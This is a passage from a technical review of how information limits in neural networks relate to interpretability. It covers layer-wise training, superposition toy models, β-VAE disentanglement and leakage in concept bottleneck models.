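| 5-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 84.63 | 83.27 | 84.66 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 93.02 | 90.40 | 91.73 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 75.61 | 69.72 | 72.03 |
| 5-layer network, Chinese traffic signs | 98.23 | 98.62 | 98.73 |

On the traffic signs, local training did slightly better than end-to-end training even without the penalty. In the deeper network on CIFAR-100, the penalty closed only about 40% of the gap. The claim of comparable performance therefore holds best for small networks and easier tasks.

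Rewarding information about the input helped in one study and hurt in another, while penalizing it helped in a third. The studies used different estimators, which probably explains much of the disagreement. A decoder-based estimate rises when a layer keeps detail that the decoder can reconstruct. The kernel estimate falls when examples move closer together, and moving them closer can make the classes easier to separate. These results don't establish a general rule for whether an early layer should carry more or less information about the input.

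Lyu and colleagues also challenge the contrast between end-to-end and layer-wise training. They tracked how closely each layer of an end-to-end network resembled its own final state over 1,000 epochs, and found that early layers settled first and deep layers much later. They conclude that end-to-end training is implicitly layer-wise. But we cannot infer which signal trained the layers from the order in which they settle. An early layer that settles quickly still learns from errors passed back through all the later layers, and the experiments with blocked signals show that this makes a large difference.

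### Modules with few connections

Restricting the connections between two parts of a network could also make each part specialize, which would make it easier to say what each part does. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, tested this with two modules of 100 units each. Every unit connects to every other unit in its module, and each module receives its own handwritten MNIST digit. The network must identify one of the two digits, and which one depends on whether both digits have the same parity. Each module therefore needs to send the other only one bit, indicating whether its digit is odd or even.

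Béna and Goodman varied the number of connections in each direction from 1 to all 10,000. They measured specialisation in three ways, none of which estimates mutual information.

- In the retraining test, they gave each module an extra layer of five units, froze everything up to that layer, and trained a new output to name either the module's own digit or the other one.
- In the masking test, they searched for the 5% of the network's weights that best named one digit, and counted how many of them lay in each module.
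- In the correlation test, they changed one digit while holding the other fixed, and checked how similar the module's activity remained.

For each test, with M(own) as the result for a module's own digit and M(other) as the result for the other digit, they computed

$$\frac{M(\text{own}) - M(\text{other})}{M(\text{own}) + M(\text{other})}.$$

A value of 1 means complete specialisation on the module's own digit, and 0 means none.

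All three measures of specialisation rose as connections became fewer, but only when very few remained. On the retraining and correlation tests, specialisation began to appear when fewer than 1% of the possible connections remained, or about 100 in each direction. The masking score began to rise earlier, but not substantially until about 11% remained. The modules of a network with 18% of the connections may therefore hardly differ in what they do, even though the network looks strongly divided on a diagram.

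The threshold is less surprising given that a hundred connections can carry far more than the one bit the task requires, which leaves room for each module to send details of its digit to the other. Similarly, in the linear network, a hidden layer of three units excluded nothing, and training determined what to leave out only when the layer was reduced to two. A restriction affects how the parts divide the work only when it brings capacity close to what the task needs.

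Béna and Goodman added the five-unit layer to the retraining test because a new output trained on all 100 units could name the digit even when the module's internal weights were random. They describe five units as enough to hold the class of a digit but too few to hold much else about the image. However, five real-valued units have no fixed limit on how many bits they can hold. The small layer instead limits how much a simple output can read from it, and it seems to work for that purpose. The agreement with the other two tests is also reassuring.

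*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025), the later, published version of this work, adds that modules specialised only when the features of their environment were meaningfully separable, and mainly when the network's resources were very tight. Specialisation also changed over time, depending on when information flowed between the modules and how much could flow. A description of what a module does may therefore be correct only some of the time, even in a toy network with a fixed layout.

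### An argument for one shared projection

These studies at least measured something inside the network. Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Student*, use the information bottleneck as an argument for a design. Their network, InherNet, is a compressed copy of a larger trained network. It replaces each large weight matrix with a single narrow projection down to r numbers, followed by several "expert heads" that expand those numbers again. A gate decides how much each head contributes for a given input:

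$$Y = \sum_{h} G_h(X)\, W_h^{\text{up}}\big(W^{\text{down}}X\big).$$

The starting weights come from the r largest singular values of the original matrix, so the projection initially keeps the strongest modes of the original layer, much as the two-unit linear network did.

Zhou and colleagues compare this with the inverted design, in which several projections down feed one shared expansion. They argue that all the heads depend on the r numbers Z in the single projection, so training will make Z keep what is useful to all of them and filter out the rest, approaching a minimal sufficient summary. They say the inverted design loses information because it adds its projections together too early.

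The evidence for the argument is task scores, not estimates of I(X;Z) or I(Z;Y). I(X;Z) would usually be infinite anyway in a deterministic network with real-valued inputs. Training minimises an ordinary task loss, with no penalty on information about the input. The narrow projection limits how many directions can pass through, but it does not by itself make training discard the irrelevant ones.

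The reasoning also has gaps. Zhou and colleagues treat X → Z → Y as a chain, but the gate takes X as a direct input, so information can reach the output without passing through Z. They also apply the data-processing inequality to the inverted design, where it correctly implies that the sum of the projections carries no more information than the separate projections. This does not show which design preserves more information, because the shared design never has separate projections and reduces the input to r numbers in its first step. With r = 1, the inverted design could even pass on coin A for some inputs and coin B for others, depending on its gate, while the shared projection always passes on the same combination.

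Zhou and colleagues' other two arguments do not depend on the information bottleneck. The first is that separate expansions can produce outputs in up to r times the number of heads directions, whereas a single expansion is limited to r. This follows from linear algebra and is a good reason to expect the shared projection to do better. The second is that all the heads send error signals back to the same projection, which Zhou and colleagues expect to align the heads on common features. These signals could also conflict, and their analysis does not rule that out.

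The shared projection usually scores higher, though less uniformly than Zhou and colleagues suggest when they write that the inverted design consistently does worse. On CIFAR-100 the shared design was more accurate in 11 of 14 comparisons and the inverted design in three. On a set of language tasks the shared design scored higher every time, sometimes by less than a tenth of a percentage point. These results are a reason to use the shared design, but they would look the same if the benefit came entirely from the larger range of outputs. One could test the explanation by training both designs and using probes to compare how much irrelevant detail can still be read from the narrow layer in each.

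## Is a layer that carries less information easier to read?

A ceiling or a penalty controls how much information a layer carries. How easily a person can read the layer also depends on how that information is spread over the units, which doesn't affect mutual information.

### Two codes for two bits

The layer of two binary units from the earlier example can store two fair coin flips, A and B, as either (A, B) or (A, A XOR B), where A XOR B is 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match. Each pair can be recovered from the other, so both pairs carry 2 bits about the coins.

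However, no single unit in the second layer carries any information about B, because A XOR B is 1 half the time whether B is 0 or 1.

| | Layer (A, B) | Layer (A, A XOR B) |
|---|---|---|
| Information about both coins, bits | 2 | 2 |
| Second unit's information about B, bits | 1 | 0 |
| Information about B that a linear classifier can use, bits | 1 | 0 |
| Effect on the network's answer of flipping the first unit | A changes | A and B both change |
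| Effect on the network's answer of flipping the second unit | B changes | B changes |

The last row poses a problem for transparency, because someone who labels units by flipping them would call the second unit "B" in both layers. In the second layer, that label correctly predicts the effect of changing the unit, but reading the unit's value as the value of B would be wrong half the time.

The bottleneck objective also cannot favour the more robust code, as Amjad and Geiger point out. If noise flips each unit 11% of the time, both layers carry roughly one bit about the pair of coins, so they still tie. But the first layer carries 0.5 bits about B and the second only 0.29, because recovering B from the second layer requires two noisy units instead of one.

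According to *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck* (2019), the same invariance holds for real-valued layers if the re-coding is continuous as well as reversible. Rotating a layer, so that each new unit is a weighted mixture of the old ones, meets both conditions. *Network Dissection* (2017) reports a test of such a rotation on 256 units of AlexNet, a convolutional network trained to recognise scenes. The rest of the network can undo the rotation, so its outputs don't change, but the rotated units matched human concepts less well. The paper concludes that a layer's power to discriminate neither requires readable units nor inevitably produces them.

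### Does usable information solve the problem?

One reply is that mutual information is the wrong measure, and that usable information, which depends on a specified reader, does distinguish the codes. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) motivates the idea with encrypted messages. An intercepted message has high mutual information with the enemy's plans, but a reader with neither the key nor enormous computing power can learn nothing from it.

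Usable information also explains some puzzling results. *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (2019) describes training reversible encoders to raise an estimate of mutual information. Every reversible encoder already had the maximum mutual information, so the true value could not change. Yet the estimate rose during training, and so did the accuracy of a linear classifier applied to the encoder's output. Raising the estimate had favoured codes that suited such a classifier.

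For a linear reader, the reply works on the two coin layers but fails on the rotated AlexNet layer. Any linear classifier for the original units can be converted into an exact equivalent for the rotated units by rotating its weights. The rotation therefore leaves the linearly usable information unchanged, even though it makes the units harder to understand. Detecting the difference requires a weaker reader, such as someone who looks at one unit at a time.

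But people can read more than one unit at a time, and anyone told to compare the two units can read B from (A, A XOR B). *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines a conditional measure of the information a reader can use in one variable beyond what another already supplies. By this measure, once the first unit is known, the second adds a full bit about B for a reader who can compare units and nothing for one who can't. A short instruction can therefore increase the usable information without changing the layer. Comparing 20 units in one's head is harder, and nobody has a formula for the set of readings people can manage.

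Seeing a unit can also make a reader's prediction worse. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version of usable information for single examples that is negative when this happens. If a person gives the right answer a probability of 1/2 before seeing a unit and 1/8 afterwards, the unit has supplied −2 bits on that example.

Since the family of human readers is unknown, readability has to be tested on people. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (2021), participants adjusted the units of a generative model to make its output match a target. The measures included how often they succeeded, how long they took and how difficult they found the task (*Selecting Interpretability Techniques for Healthcare Machine Learning models*, 2024). On synthetic data, participants did better with models whose units held separate factors, such as position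 or size, than with plain autoencoders, and this was the largest difference between models. Differences were smaller and less consistent in tests where people examined one unit at a time. With handwritten digits, participants who thought aloud also gave more labels, and more consistent ones, to models trained to separate factors.

These results support the idea that form matters to human readers, but they do not connect ease of reading with the number of bits. *Use and usability* (2026), a review of what different fields mean by "representation", treats useful information and usable format as distinct properties, either of which a state can have without the other.

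### How a narrow layer comes to mix features

Narrowing a layer can make its information harder to read. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units by representing them as overlapping directions. This produces polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated features.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated this in a small network that compresses a list of features x into a narrower layer h and then tries to recover them:

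$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b).$$

Each feature is zero most of the time and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The loss is the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance. Column i of W is the direction in the layer that represents feature i.

The smallest case has two equally important features and one unit. Each feature is active with probability p. The network could use the unit for x₁ and always output the mean of x₂. The expected loss is then the variance of x₂, which is p/3 − p²/4. Alternatively, it could store both features in opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂, and read a positive h as x₁ and a negative h as x₂. If only one feature is active, it recovers both values exactly. If both are active, each output is too low by the smaller of the two values. The expected loss is then p²/3.

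Sharing the unit gives the lower loss whenever p is below 4/7. At p = 0.1, its loss is 0.0033, compared with 0.031 for ignoring x₂. If x₂ is only a tenth as important as x₁, sharing gives the lower loss only when p is below 0.16. Elhage and colleagues compared such options over a range of importance and sparsity, and found that trained networks switched abruptly between them, much as the calculation predicts.

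The ReLU makes this possible. When only x₁ is active, it pushes the output for x₂ below zero, and the ReLU sets that output to zero, which is the correct answer. A linear network can't make this correction, so it keeps only as many features as it has units, as the linear network with three modes did.

Elhage and colleagues trained a network with two units to represent five features of different importance. When the features were always active, the network stored only the two most important, each in its own direction. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, in directions that form a pentagon. If the first feature's direction lies along the first unit, the five features at full strength change that unit by 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. A reading of 0.31 could then mean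 a weak first feature, or a second or fifth feature at full strength.

The shared unit shows that a layer carrying fewer bits can be harder to read. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are either on or off, and each is independently on 10% of the time. Two separate units carry 0.94 bits in total, and each has one meaning. The single unit x₁ − x₂ carries 0.86 bits, but it has two meanings, and a value of 0 can mean that both features are off or that both are on.

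The hidden layer in this model has no activation function, so it can be rotated freely and nothing ties features to individual units. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained a network with a ReLU on the hidden units, which had to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 units. Every unit was dedicated to one feature when features were always active, but all units became highly polysemantic when features were active only once in a thousand times. At sparsity levels between these, many units had one main feature that accounted for their strongest activations and others that appeared in weaker ones. Someone who labeled such a unit by its strongest activations alone would miss the other features.

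*Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) gives part of this stronger mathematical support. It proves upper and lower bounds on the reconstruction loss for activation functions that raise their input to a power, and the bounds are tight when features are very sparse.

### How a layer divides its capacity among features

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measure how much of a layer each feature gets. (Their "capacity" is a share of the layer's dimensions, not a number of bits.) If Wᵢ is the direction for feature i, its share is

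$$C_i = \frac{(W_i\cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i\cdot W_j)^2}.$$

A feature at right angles to all others has a share of 1, each member of an opposite pair has 1/2, and each feature in the pentagon has 2/5. The shares cannot add up to more than the number of units.

At the best allocation, slightly increasing the share of any feature that has part of a dimension would reduce the loss by the same amount. A feature gets a whole dimension if even the last small increment reduces the loss by more than this amount, and gets nothing if even the first reduces it by less. The reasoning is the same as in water-filling, except that here no feature can hold more than one dimension.

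Scherlis and colleagues solved this exactly for a network that predicts a weighted sum of squared features. With vᵢ as the importance of feature i,

$$C_i = \frac{k-1}{k-3}\cdot\frac{v_i}{\lambda} - \frac{2}{k-3}, \quad \text{limited to the range 0 to 1.}$$

λ is set so that the shares add up to the width of the layer. Kurtosis, k, is high for features that are rarely active. If a feature is always either 0 or a fixed amount above or below 0, with the positive and negative values equally common, k is 1 divided by the fraction of the time the feature is active. If k is 3 or less, features never share a dimension.

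For an example, take four features of importance 6, 1, 1 and 0.1, each active one time in eleven, so that k = 11.

| Units in the layer | Shares of the four features |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 1, ½, ½, 0 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

Narrowing the layer from three units to two makes two features share a dimension, and narrowing it to one ends the sharing because the network drops both. Narrowing can therefore make a layer harder to read and then easier again, though by then it has lost features. Elhage and colleagues found something similar with 400 equally important features. Halving a layer that was already far too narrow for them roughly halved the number of features stored and left the degree of overlap unchanged.

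Scherlis and colleagues note that rotating the layer doesn't change any feature's share of the dimensions. A feature with a whole dimension to itself may therefore still be spread over every unit.

### Can entropy count the features?

In a real network nobody knows the features in advance. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate them with a sparse autoencoder, a wide network trained to rebuild a layer's activations while keeping few of its own units active. They take pᵢ as feature i's share of all the activation in the sparse autoencoder, and calculate

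$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad \psi = \frac{F}{N},$$

where H is in nats and N is the number of units in the original layer. Four features with equal shares give F = 4, so in a layer of two units ψ is 2. Bereska and colleagues interpret a value above 1 as superposition. In 100 toy networks with 20 features and five units, the estimate had a correlation of 0.94 with a reference value calculated from the weights.

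This entropy describes how activation is divided among features, not how much information the layer carries about the input. F is also not literally the number of units needed to avoid overlap, although Bereska and colleagues describe it that way. For example, four independent features with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give F = 2.6. In a layer of three units, ψ would be below 1 even though the features must overlap, because four directions cannot all be at right angles in three dimensions. F also depends on the size of the sparse autoencoder and on how strongly its training favours sparsity. Bereska and colleagues recommend using F to compare networks measured in the same way, which is a safer use.

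Bereska and colleagues found that narrowing a layer does not always cause superposition. They compressed small transformers that reverse or sort a sequence. As the layer in the reversal model narrowed from 45 dimensions, ψ rose from about 0.3 to 1. With further narrowing, the number of features fell in step with the width and performance eventually collapsed, but ψ did not go above 1. They think this is because these tasks need most features on most inputs, so overlapping features would constantly interfere with each other.

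Having fewer effective features does not guarantee that a layer's units are readable either. Dropout reduced the number of effective features by up to half, but earlier work had found that it makes units more polysemantic. Bereska and colleagues suggest that the network stores each feature in several units so that the feature survives if one unit is dropped, which leaves room for fewer features. If so, each feature is harder to locate even though the layer holds fewer of them.

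### The case for raising capacity slowly

The best evidence that a limit on information can produce readable units comes from variational autoencoders. For each image, the encoder gives every unit of a narrow layer a mean and a noise level, and the decoder rebuilds the image from the noisy values. The training objective penalizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of these values and a standard normal distribution, which is the same for every image. Averaged over images, this divergence is an upper bound on the information that the layer carries about the image.

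A design called the β-VAE multiplies the divergence by β, usually greater than 1, which reduces the information the layer carries. Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, trained networks of this kind on images of a blob that varied only in horizontal and vertical position. With β = 1, the network spread the two coordinates over four units, and small changes to a unit sometimes made the blob jump. With β = 150, it used two units, and changing them moved the blob smoothly.

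High β also blurs the reconstructions, so Burgess and colleagues replaced it with a target that rises during training. The network maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[\log p(x \mid z)] - \gamma\,\big|D_{KL}[\,q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\,] - C\,\big|,$$

where the target C goes from 0 to 25 nats (about 36 bits) and a large γ keeps the divergence close to it. With very few bits to spend, the network should encode whatever most improves the reconstruction. For a white shape on a black background, that is position, since a shape drawn a few pixels off gets almost every edge wrong. Once position is precise enough, extra bits are worth more if they describe something else, such as size.

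Burgess and colleagues tested this order in a simplified model. Below 5 nats, the model encoded only position. Size was visible at 7.3 nats, shape at 15.4 and rotation at 23.8. But the model received the true factors as its input and only had to learn how precisely to transmit each one, so it could not have mixed them up. The test therefore supports the order in which factors become worth encoding, but it doesn't show that a model would separate them into different units.

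The evidence for the separation comes from what the full autoencoder learned from coloured shapes. When Burgess and colleagues varied one unit at a time, the images changed in vertical position, horizontal position, size, shape, rotation or colour, and little else. The reconstructions were also sharp. On pictures of chairs, single units seemed to control viewing angle, size, or the style of the legs and back.

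Their explanation depends on both the form of the noise and the number of bits. Each unit has an independent noise level. A factor that matters more to the reconstruction needs less noise, so two factors of unequal importance are best kept in separate units. *Curiosity Driven Exploration of Learned Disentangled Goal Spaces* (2018) gives an example with two balls that moved independently. The network usually separated their positions. The paper's explanation is that the network learned the larger ball first because errors in reconstructing it increased the loss more.

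If two factors have equal value, the pressure to separate them disappears. The simplified model gave horizontal and vertical position equal capacity, so this explanation does not account for why the full autoencoder separated them. The loss also measures error in pixels, so the network may encode a small detail last even if a person cares about it.

### Why separation cannot be guaranteed

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that no method can, in general, recover separate factors from unlabelled data. Suppose independent factors z generate the images. There are infinitely many reversible maps f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, but every component of f(z) depends on every factor. A generator that starts from f(z) and first undoes the map produces the same images with the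 same frequencies, so a method given only images cannot determine which set of factors is the true one.

For example, if two independent factors have standard bell curves, their sum and difference, each divided by √2, are also independent and have standard bell curves, yet each mixes both originals. For other distributions, one can convert each factor to a standard bell curve, mix them in the same way, and convert back. Similarly, if A and B are independent fair coins, so are A and A XOR B.

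The theorem does not rule out success on data with suitable structure, such as factors that differ in how many pixels they affect, so Locatello and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven data sets, using six methods, six settings of each method's main strength parameter and 50 random starts. One method, from Burgess and colleagues, slowly raises the capacity during training. They scored the models with six measures of how well the factors were separated, all of which require knowing the true factors.

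The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores on average. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the random start explained the rest. A lucky run with a poor setting often beat an unlucky run with a good one. No score calculated without the true factors reliably identified the good runs. Settings chosen on one data set did at least as well as a random model on another in only 59.3% of trials, even when both used the same measure of separation.

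The methods constrain the noisy values of each unit, but people usually read the unit's mean instead. For most of the methods tested, stronger constraints made the noisy values less dependent on each other but made the means more dependent on each other.

These experiments used simple images and fixed ranges of settings, and did not test human understanding. A particular model may still be readable, but the experiments undermine the assumption that a training method makes a model's units readable, because someone has to check each model against known factors.

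Later work has tended to supplement the capacity limit. *Closed-Loop Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement with β-VAE Distillation and Diffusion Probabilistic Feedback* (2024) argues that hand-set schedules for C are hard to control and may harm separation on some data, and proposes using a diffusion model to raise the capacity automatically. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) keeps the gradual schedule but adds a separate penalty on dependence between units. Such a penalty could not distinguish (A, B) from (A, A XOR B), because the units are independent in both. Choosing (A, B) requires some outside knowledge, such as labels for B, and Locatello and colleagues urge researchers to state where that knowledge enters.

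## If each unit must predict a named concept, does other information stay out?

The outside knowledge that favours (A, B) over (A, A XOR B) can come from people who label the training examples. In a concept bottleneck model, each unit of one layer must predict a labelled concept, and the network computes its answer from those predictions. For example, a model that grades arthritis in knee X-rays first predicts features such as bone spurs, then computes the grade from them. Koh and colleagues, in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), write such a network as f(g(x)), where the encoder g turns the input x into concept predictions ĉ and the head f turns ĉ into an answer.

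A person can read the predictions or intervene by replacing a wrong prediction with the right value. Both uses assume that the unit for bone spurs, for example, carries only information about bone spurs. Leakage is information in a concept unit beyond what the concept's true value supplies.

### Training methods and concept codes

Designers train the two parts in one of three ways. In independent training, the encoder learns to predict the concepts, and the head separately learns to predict the answer from their true values. Sequential training uses the same encoder but trains the head on the encoder's predictions. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise

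$$L_{\text{answer}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{concepts}},$$

where λ sets how much errors on the concepts count. At λ = 0 the concept labels have no effect.

The units can also take different forms. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) call a model "hard" if it is trained independently and its head receives only yes-or-no values. Their "soft" models are trained jointly and pass on probabilities. Logit models pass on the unbounded number that a sigmoid would turn into a probability. Embedding models give each concept two vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent", and pass the head a mixture of the two, weighted by the predicted probability.

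Koh and colleagues found that networks trained with any of the three methods were about as accurate as ordinary networks. This is a good result if the concepts contain all the information needed for the answer. If they don't, the missing information must be reaching the head some other way.

### Why there is room for more

A soft unit has far more than two states, and many of them round to the same concept value. Suppose that c₁ and c₂ are independent and each true half the time, the answer is y = c₁ OR c₂, and only c₁ has a label. The true value of c₁ leaves half a bit of uncertainty about y. A joint model can remove it with a single unit:

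| c₁ | c₂ | Unit's output | Concept prediction, rounded | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 0.99 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

The concept prediction is always correct, and so is a head that answers 1 whenever the output exceeds 0.05. Compared with a unit that outputs 0.01 whenever c₁ is false, this one adds only 0.034 bits to the average concept loss and can reduce the loss on the answer by 0.5 bits. The leak therefore lowers the joint loss unless λ, the weight on the concept loss, is above about 14.5. If the middle output is 0.02 instead of 0.10, λ has to exceed about 137. The head then needs larger weights to tell the outputs apart, but the loss doesn't penalize large weights.

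In general, the loss on the answer can fall in this way by at most I(X;Y|C), the information that the input has about the answer beyond the true concepts C. This bound is zero when the concepts determine the answer, so the incentive to let in other information is greatest when the list of concepts is incomplete. The concept loss does little to keep that information out, because it only requires each unit to predict its concept. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adds the requirement that the concept also predict the unit.

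The leak also spoils interventions. When c₁ is false and c₂ is true, a person who checks the unit will agree that c₁ is false. If they confirm this by setting the unit to exactly 0, the model's answer changes from right to wrong.

### The first demonstrations

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained models with only one concept unit on knee X-rays. For comparison, they gave a head the true value of the same concept. If the unit carries only its concept, the model should do no better than that head. The table shows the root-mean-square error on the arthritis grade for two of the ten concepts, and for all ten together.

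| Model | First concept alone | Tenth concept alone | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Head given true values | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

With the tenth concept alone, the joint model did almost as well as with all ten, although the concept's true value predicts the grade poorly. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training may be the only method that works as intended, because it trains the head only on true values. Sequential models had a lower error than the head with true values for nine of the ten concepts, although the paper describes the two as similar. The difference was at most 0.09, whereas the joint models' advantage ranged from 0.11 to 0.36.

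That small advantage is a sign of leakage, which Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed more clearly in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained an encoder to recognise two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on handwritten digits that included no 4s or 5s, so both concepts were always false and carried no information. A second network, trained afterwards on the encoder's two probabilities, still distinguished odd digits from even ones with 69% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. This implies that the probabilities carried at least about 0.1 bits of information about parity, all of it leakage.

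The encoder was not trained on the parity task, so its training did not reward encoding information about parity. The extra information comes from the probabilities themselves, which vary with an image's distance from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". That distance happened to follow the images' main direction of variation, and position along this direction alone predicts parity with 86% accuracy.

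Mahinpei and colleagues also tested a joint model with a missing concept. The model had to predict whether at least two of three independent concepts were true, but it had labels and units for only two of them. They measured the AUC, the probability that a model gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. A classifier given the true values of two concepts reached 0.875, the highest AUC possible from those values alone, while the joint model reached 0.999. Each of the joint model's units predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75, so the information was spread over both. When they added a third, unlabelled unit, it did not reliably capture the missing concept.

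Hard units restore the limit of one bit per unit, but this limit may be much higher than the task requires. A common data set of bird photographs has 112 concepts, which allows up to 112 bits, while naming one of its 200 species takes fewer than eight. Hard units can also leak information through their mistakes. If a detector for 4s has false positives that are mostly 9s, its yes-or-no output carries information about parity. A sequentially trained head can learn to use those mistakes, but an independently trained one cannot. Mahinpei and colleagues warn that leakage may also persist with hard concepts because even a modest number of meaningless, randomly chosen yes-or-no concepts capture a good deal about the data. But the true values of such concepts carry much of that information too, so their warning is mainly about the choice of concepts.

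Hard, independently trained models lose accuracy because the encoder and head cannot adapt to each other, according to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes how Havasi and colleagues (2022) tried to recover this accuracy while keeping the concepts hard. They predicted the concepts one after another, so that each prediction could take account of the earlier ones, and added a separate hard channel for information that the named concepts lack.

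### Scoring two kinds of leakage

Parisini and colleagues used the same OR task, but with labels for both c₁ and c₂. The true concepts then determine the answer, so a model can predict it without leakage. In a hard model, the outputs of the first unit mostly lay near 0 and 1, as they should. In a soft model with λ = 1, they also varied with c₂ and with the answer. At λ = 0.01, their distribution resembled the answer's more than c₁'s. At a threshold of one half, the hard model and the soft model with λ = 1 predicted the concepts about equally well, so concept accuracy did not reveal the difference.

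They separate information that a unit carries about the answer from information that it carries about other concepts. The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) for concept i is

$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c_i;y) - I(c_i;y)}{H(y)}\right),$$

and the interconcept leakage score (ICL) for concepts i and j is

$$\text{ICL}_{ij} = \max\!\big(0,\ R(\hat c_i,\hat c_j) - R(c_i,c_j)\big), \quad\text{where}\quad R(a,b) = \frac{I(a;b)}{\sqrt{H(a)\,H(b)}}.$$

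A model's overall scores are averages over concepts and over pairs. In the OR task with independent, evenly split concepts, y has 0.81 bits of entropy, and each true concept gives 0.31 bits of information about y. If both units copied y, the CTL would be 0.62 and the ICL would be 1.

The estimates come from the Kraskov–Stögbauer–Grassberger method, which uses the distances between each example and its nearest neighbours (three in this case). The CTL is more reliable than the ICL, because information about the answer cannot exceed the answer's entropy, H(y). The ICL divides by the entropy of the units, which is infinite for continuous values, so its size depends on the estimator and the sample.

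To test the scores, Parisini and colleagues trained soft and logit models with many values of λ. In each model, they replaced every concept prediction with its true value and measured how far accuracy fell below that of a head trained on true concepts. They then correlated this shortfall with each leakage score and with an older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score (OIS), which uses small networks to predict each concept from the units for the other concepts.

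| Data | CTL | ICL | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy table, weakly related concepts | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Toy table, strongly related concepts | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| Simple 2D shapes, unrelated concepts | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Simple 2D shapes, related concepts | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Simple 3D shapes, unrelated concepts | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Simple 3D shapes, related concepts | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
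| Birds | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Skin lesions | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

The correlation was statistically significant on all eight data sets for CTL and on five for ICL. Both scores were close to zero for hard models, while the OIS was not. Still, a correlation of 0.49 accounts for only about a quarter of the variance, and it comes from one of the two sets of real photographs. The correlations also partly reflect differences in λ, which varies greatly among the models in each row and affects both leakage and the response to interventions.

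Comparing matched models avoids some of this difficulty. On the toy table, a soft model and a logit model, both with λ = 5, predicted concepts and answers with at least 99% accuracy. When given true concept values, the soft model lost no accuracy, while the logit model lost 30 percentage points. On the 3D shapes, two soft models predicted every concept and answer correctly. When given true values, the one with λ = 0.1 lost no accuracy, but the one with λ = 0.01 lost 67 points. In both comparisons, the model that lost accuracy had the higher leakage scores.

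### What makes models leak

Parisini and colleagues identify four causes of leakage, including weak concept supervision. Leakage fell as λ, the weight on concept supervision, rose, but it levelled off above zero, as the calculation for the OR task would suggest. When λ was very large, leakage rose again on the 3D shapes, and on the toy table only three of five training runs exceeded 90% accuracy at λ = 10, 20 or 50.

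A second cause of leakage is a code that can express more than the concept needs. For yes-or-no concepts, logit models leaked more than soft ones even at the best λ, and raising λ reduced their leakage less.

Removing some of the concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 combinations of data set and λ, as expected from the early demonstrations. On the bird photographs, the experimenters kept 22 of the 112 concepts, and a head given the true values of those 22 reached 83.6% accuracy instead of 100%. Models with missing concepts were about as accurate as models with complete sets when λ was low, because leakage made up the difference, but they became less accurate when λ was high.

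The head can also be too simple to compute the answer from clean concepts, so the encoder has to compute part of it. Linear heads on non-linear tasks increased leakage in seven of nine combinations. The toy table is a puzzling choice of non-linear task, however, because a linear head can compute its altered answer. That answer is yes if c₁ + c₂ + c₃ − c₁c₂ is at least 2, which means that c₃ is true along with c₁ or c₂. A linear head can check this by testing whether c₁ + c₂ + 2c₃ is at least 3. The article's low accuracy of 68.7% for a linear head with true concepts must therefore have another explanation.

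In embedding models, the concept loss applies to the probability but not directly to the two vectors, which can carry any other information about the input to the head. Parisini and colleagues found that task accuracy rose with how much information the vectors carried about the answer and did not follow concept accuracy. Stronger concept supervision even increased the vectors' information about other concepts.

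These models often respond well to interventions because their training includes them. But on the bird dataset and the toy tabular dataset, the vector that a correct intervention selects carried more information about the answer than the alternative vector. An intervention may therefore improve the answer partly by selecting the more informative vector, so a good response to interventions does not rule out leakage.

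### A measure that takes all the concepts into account

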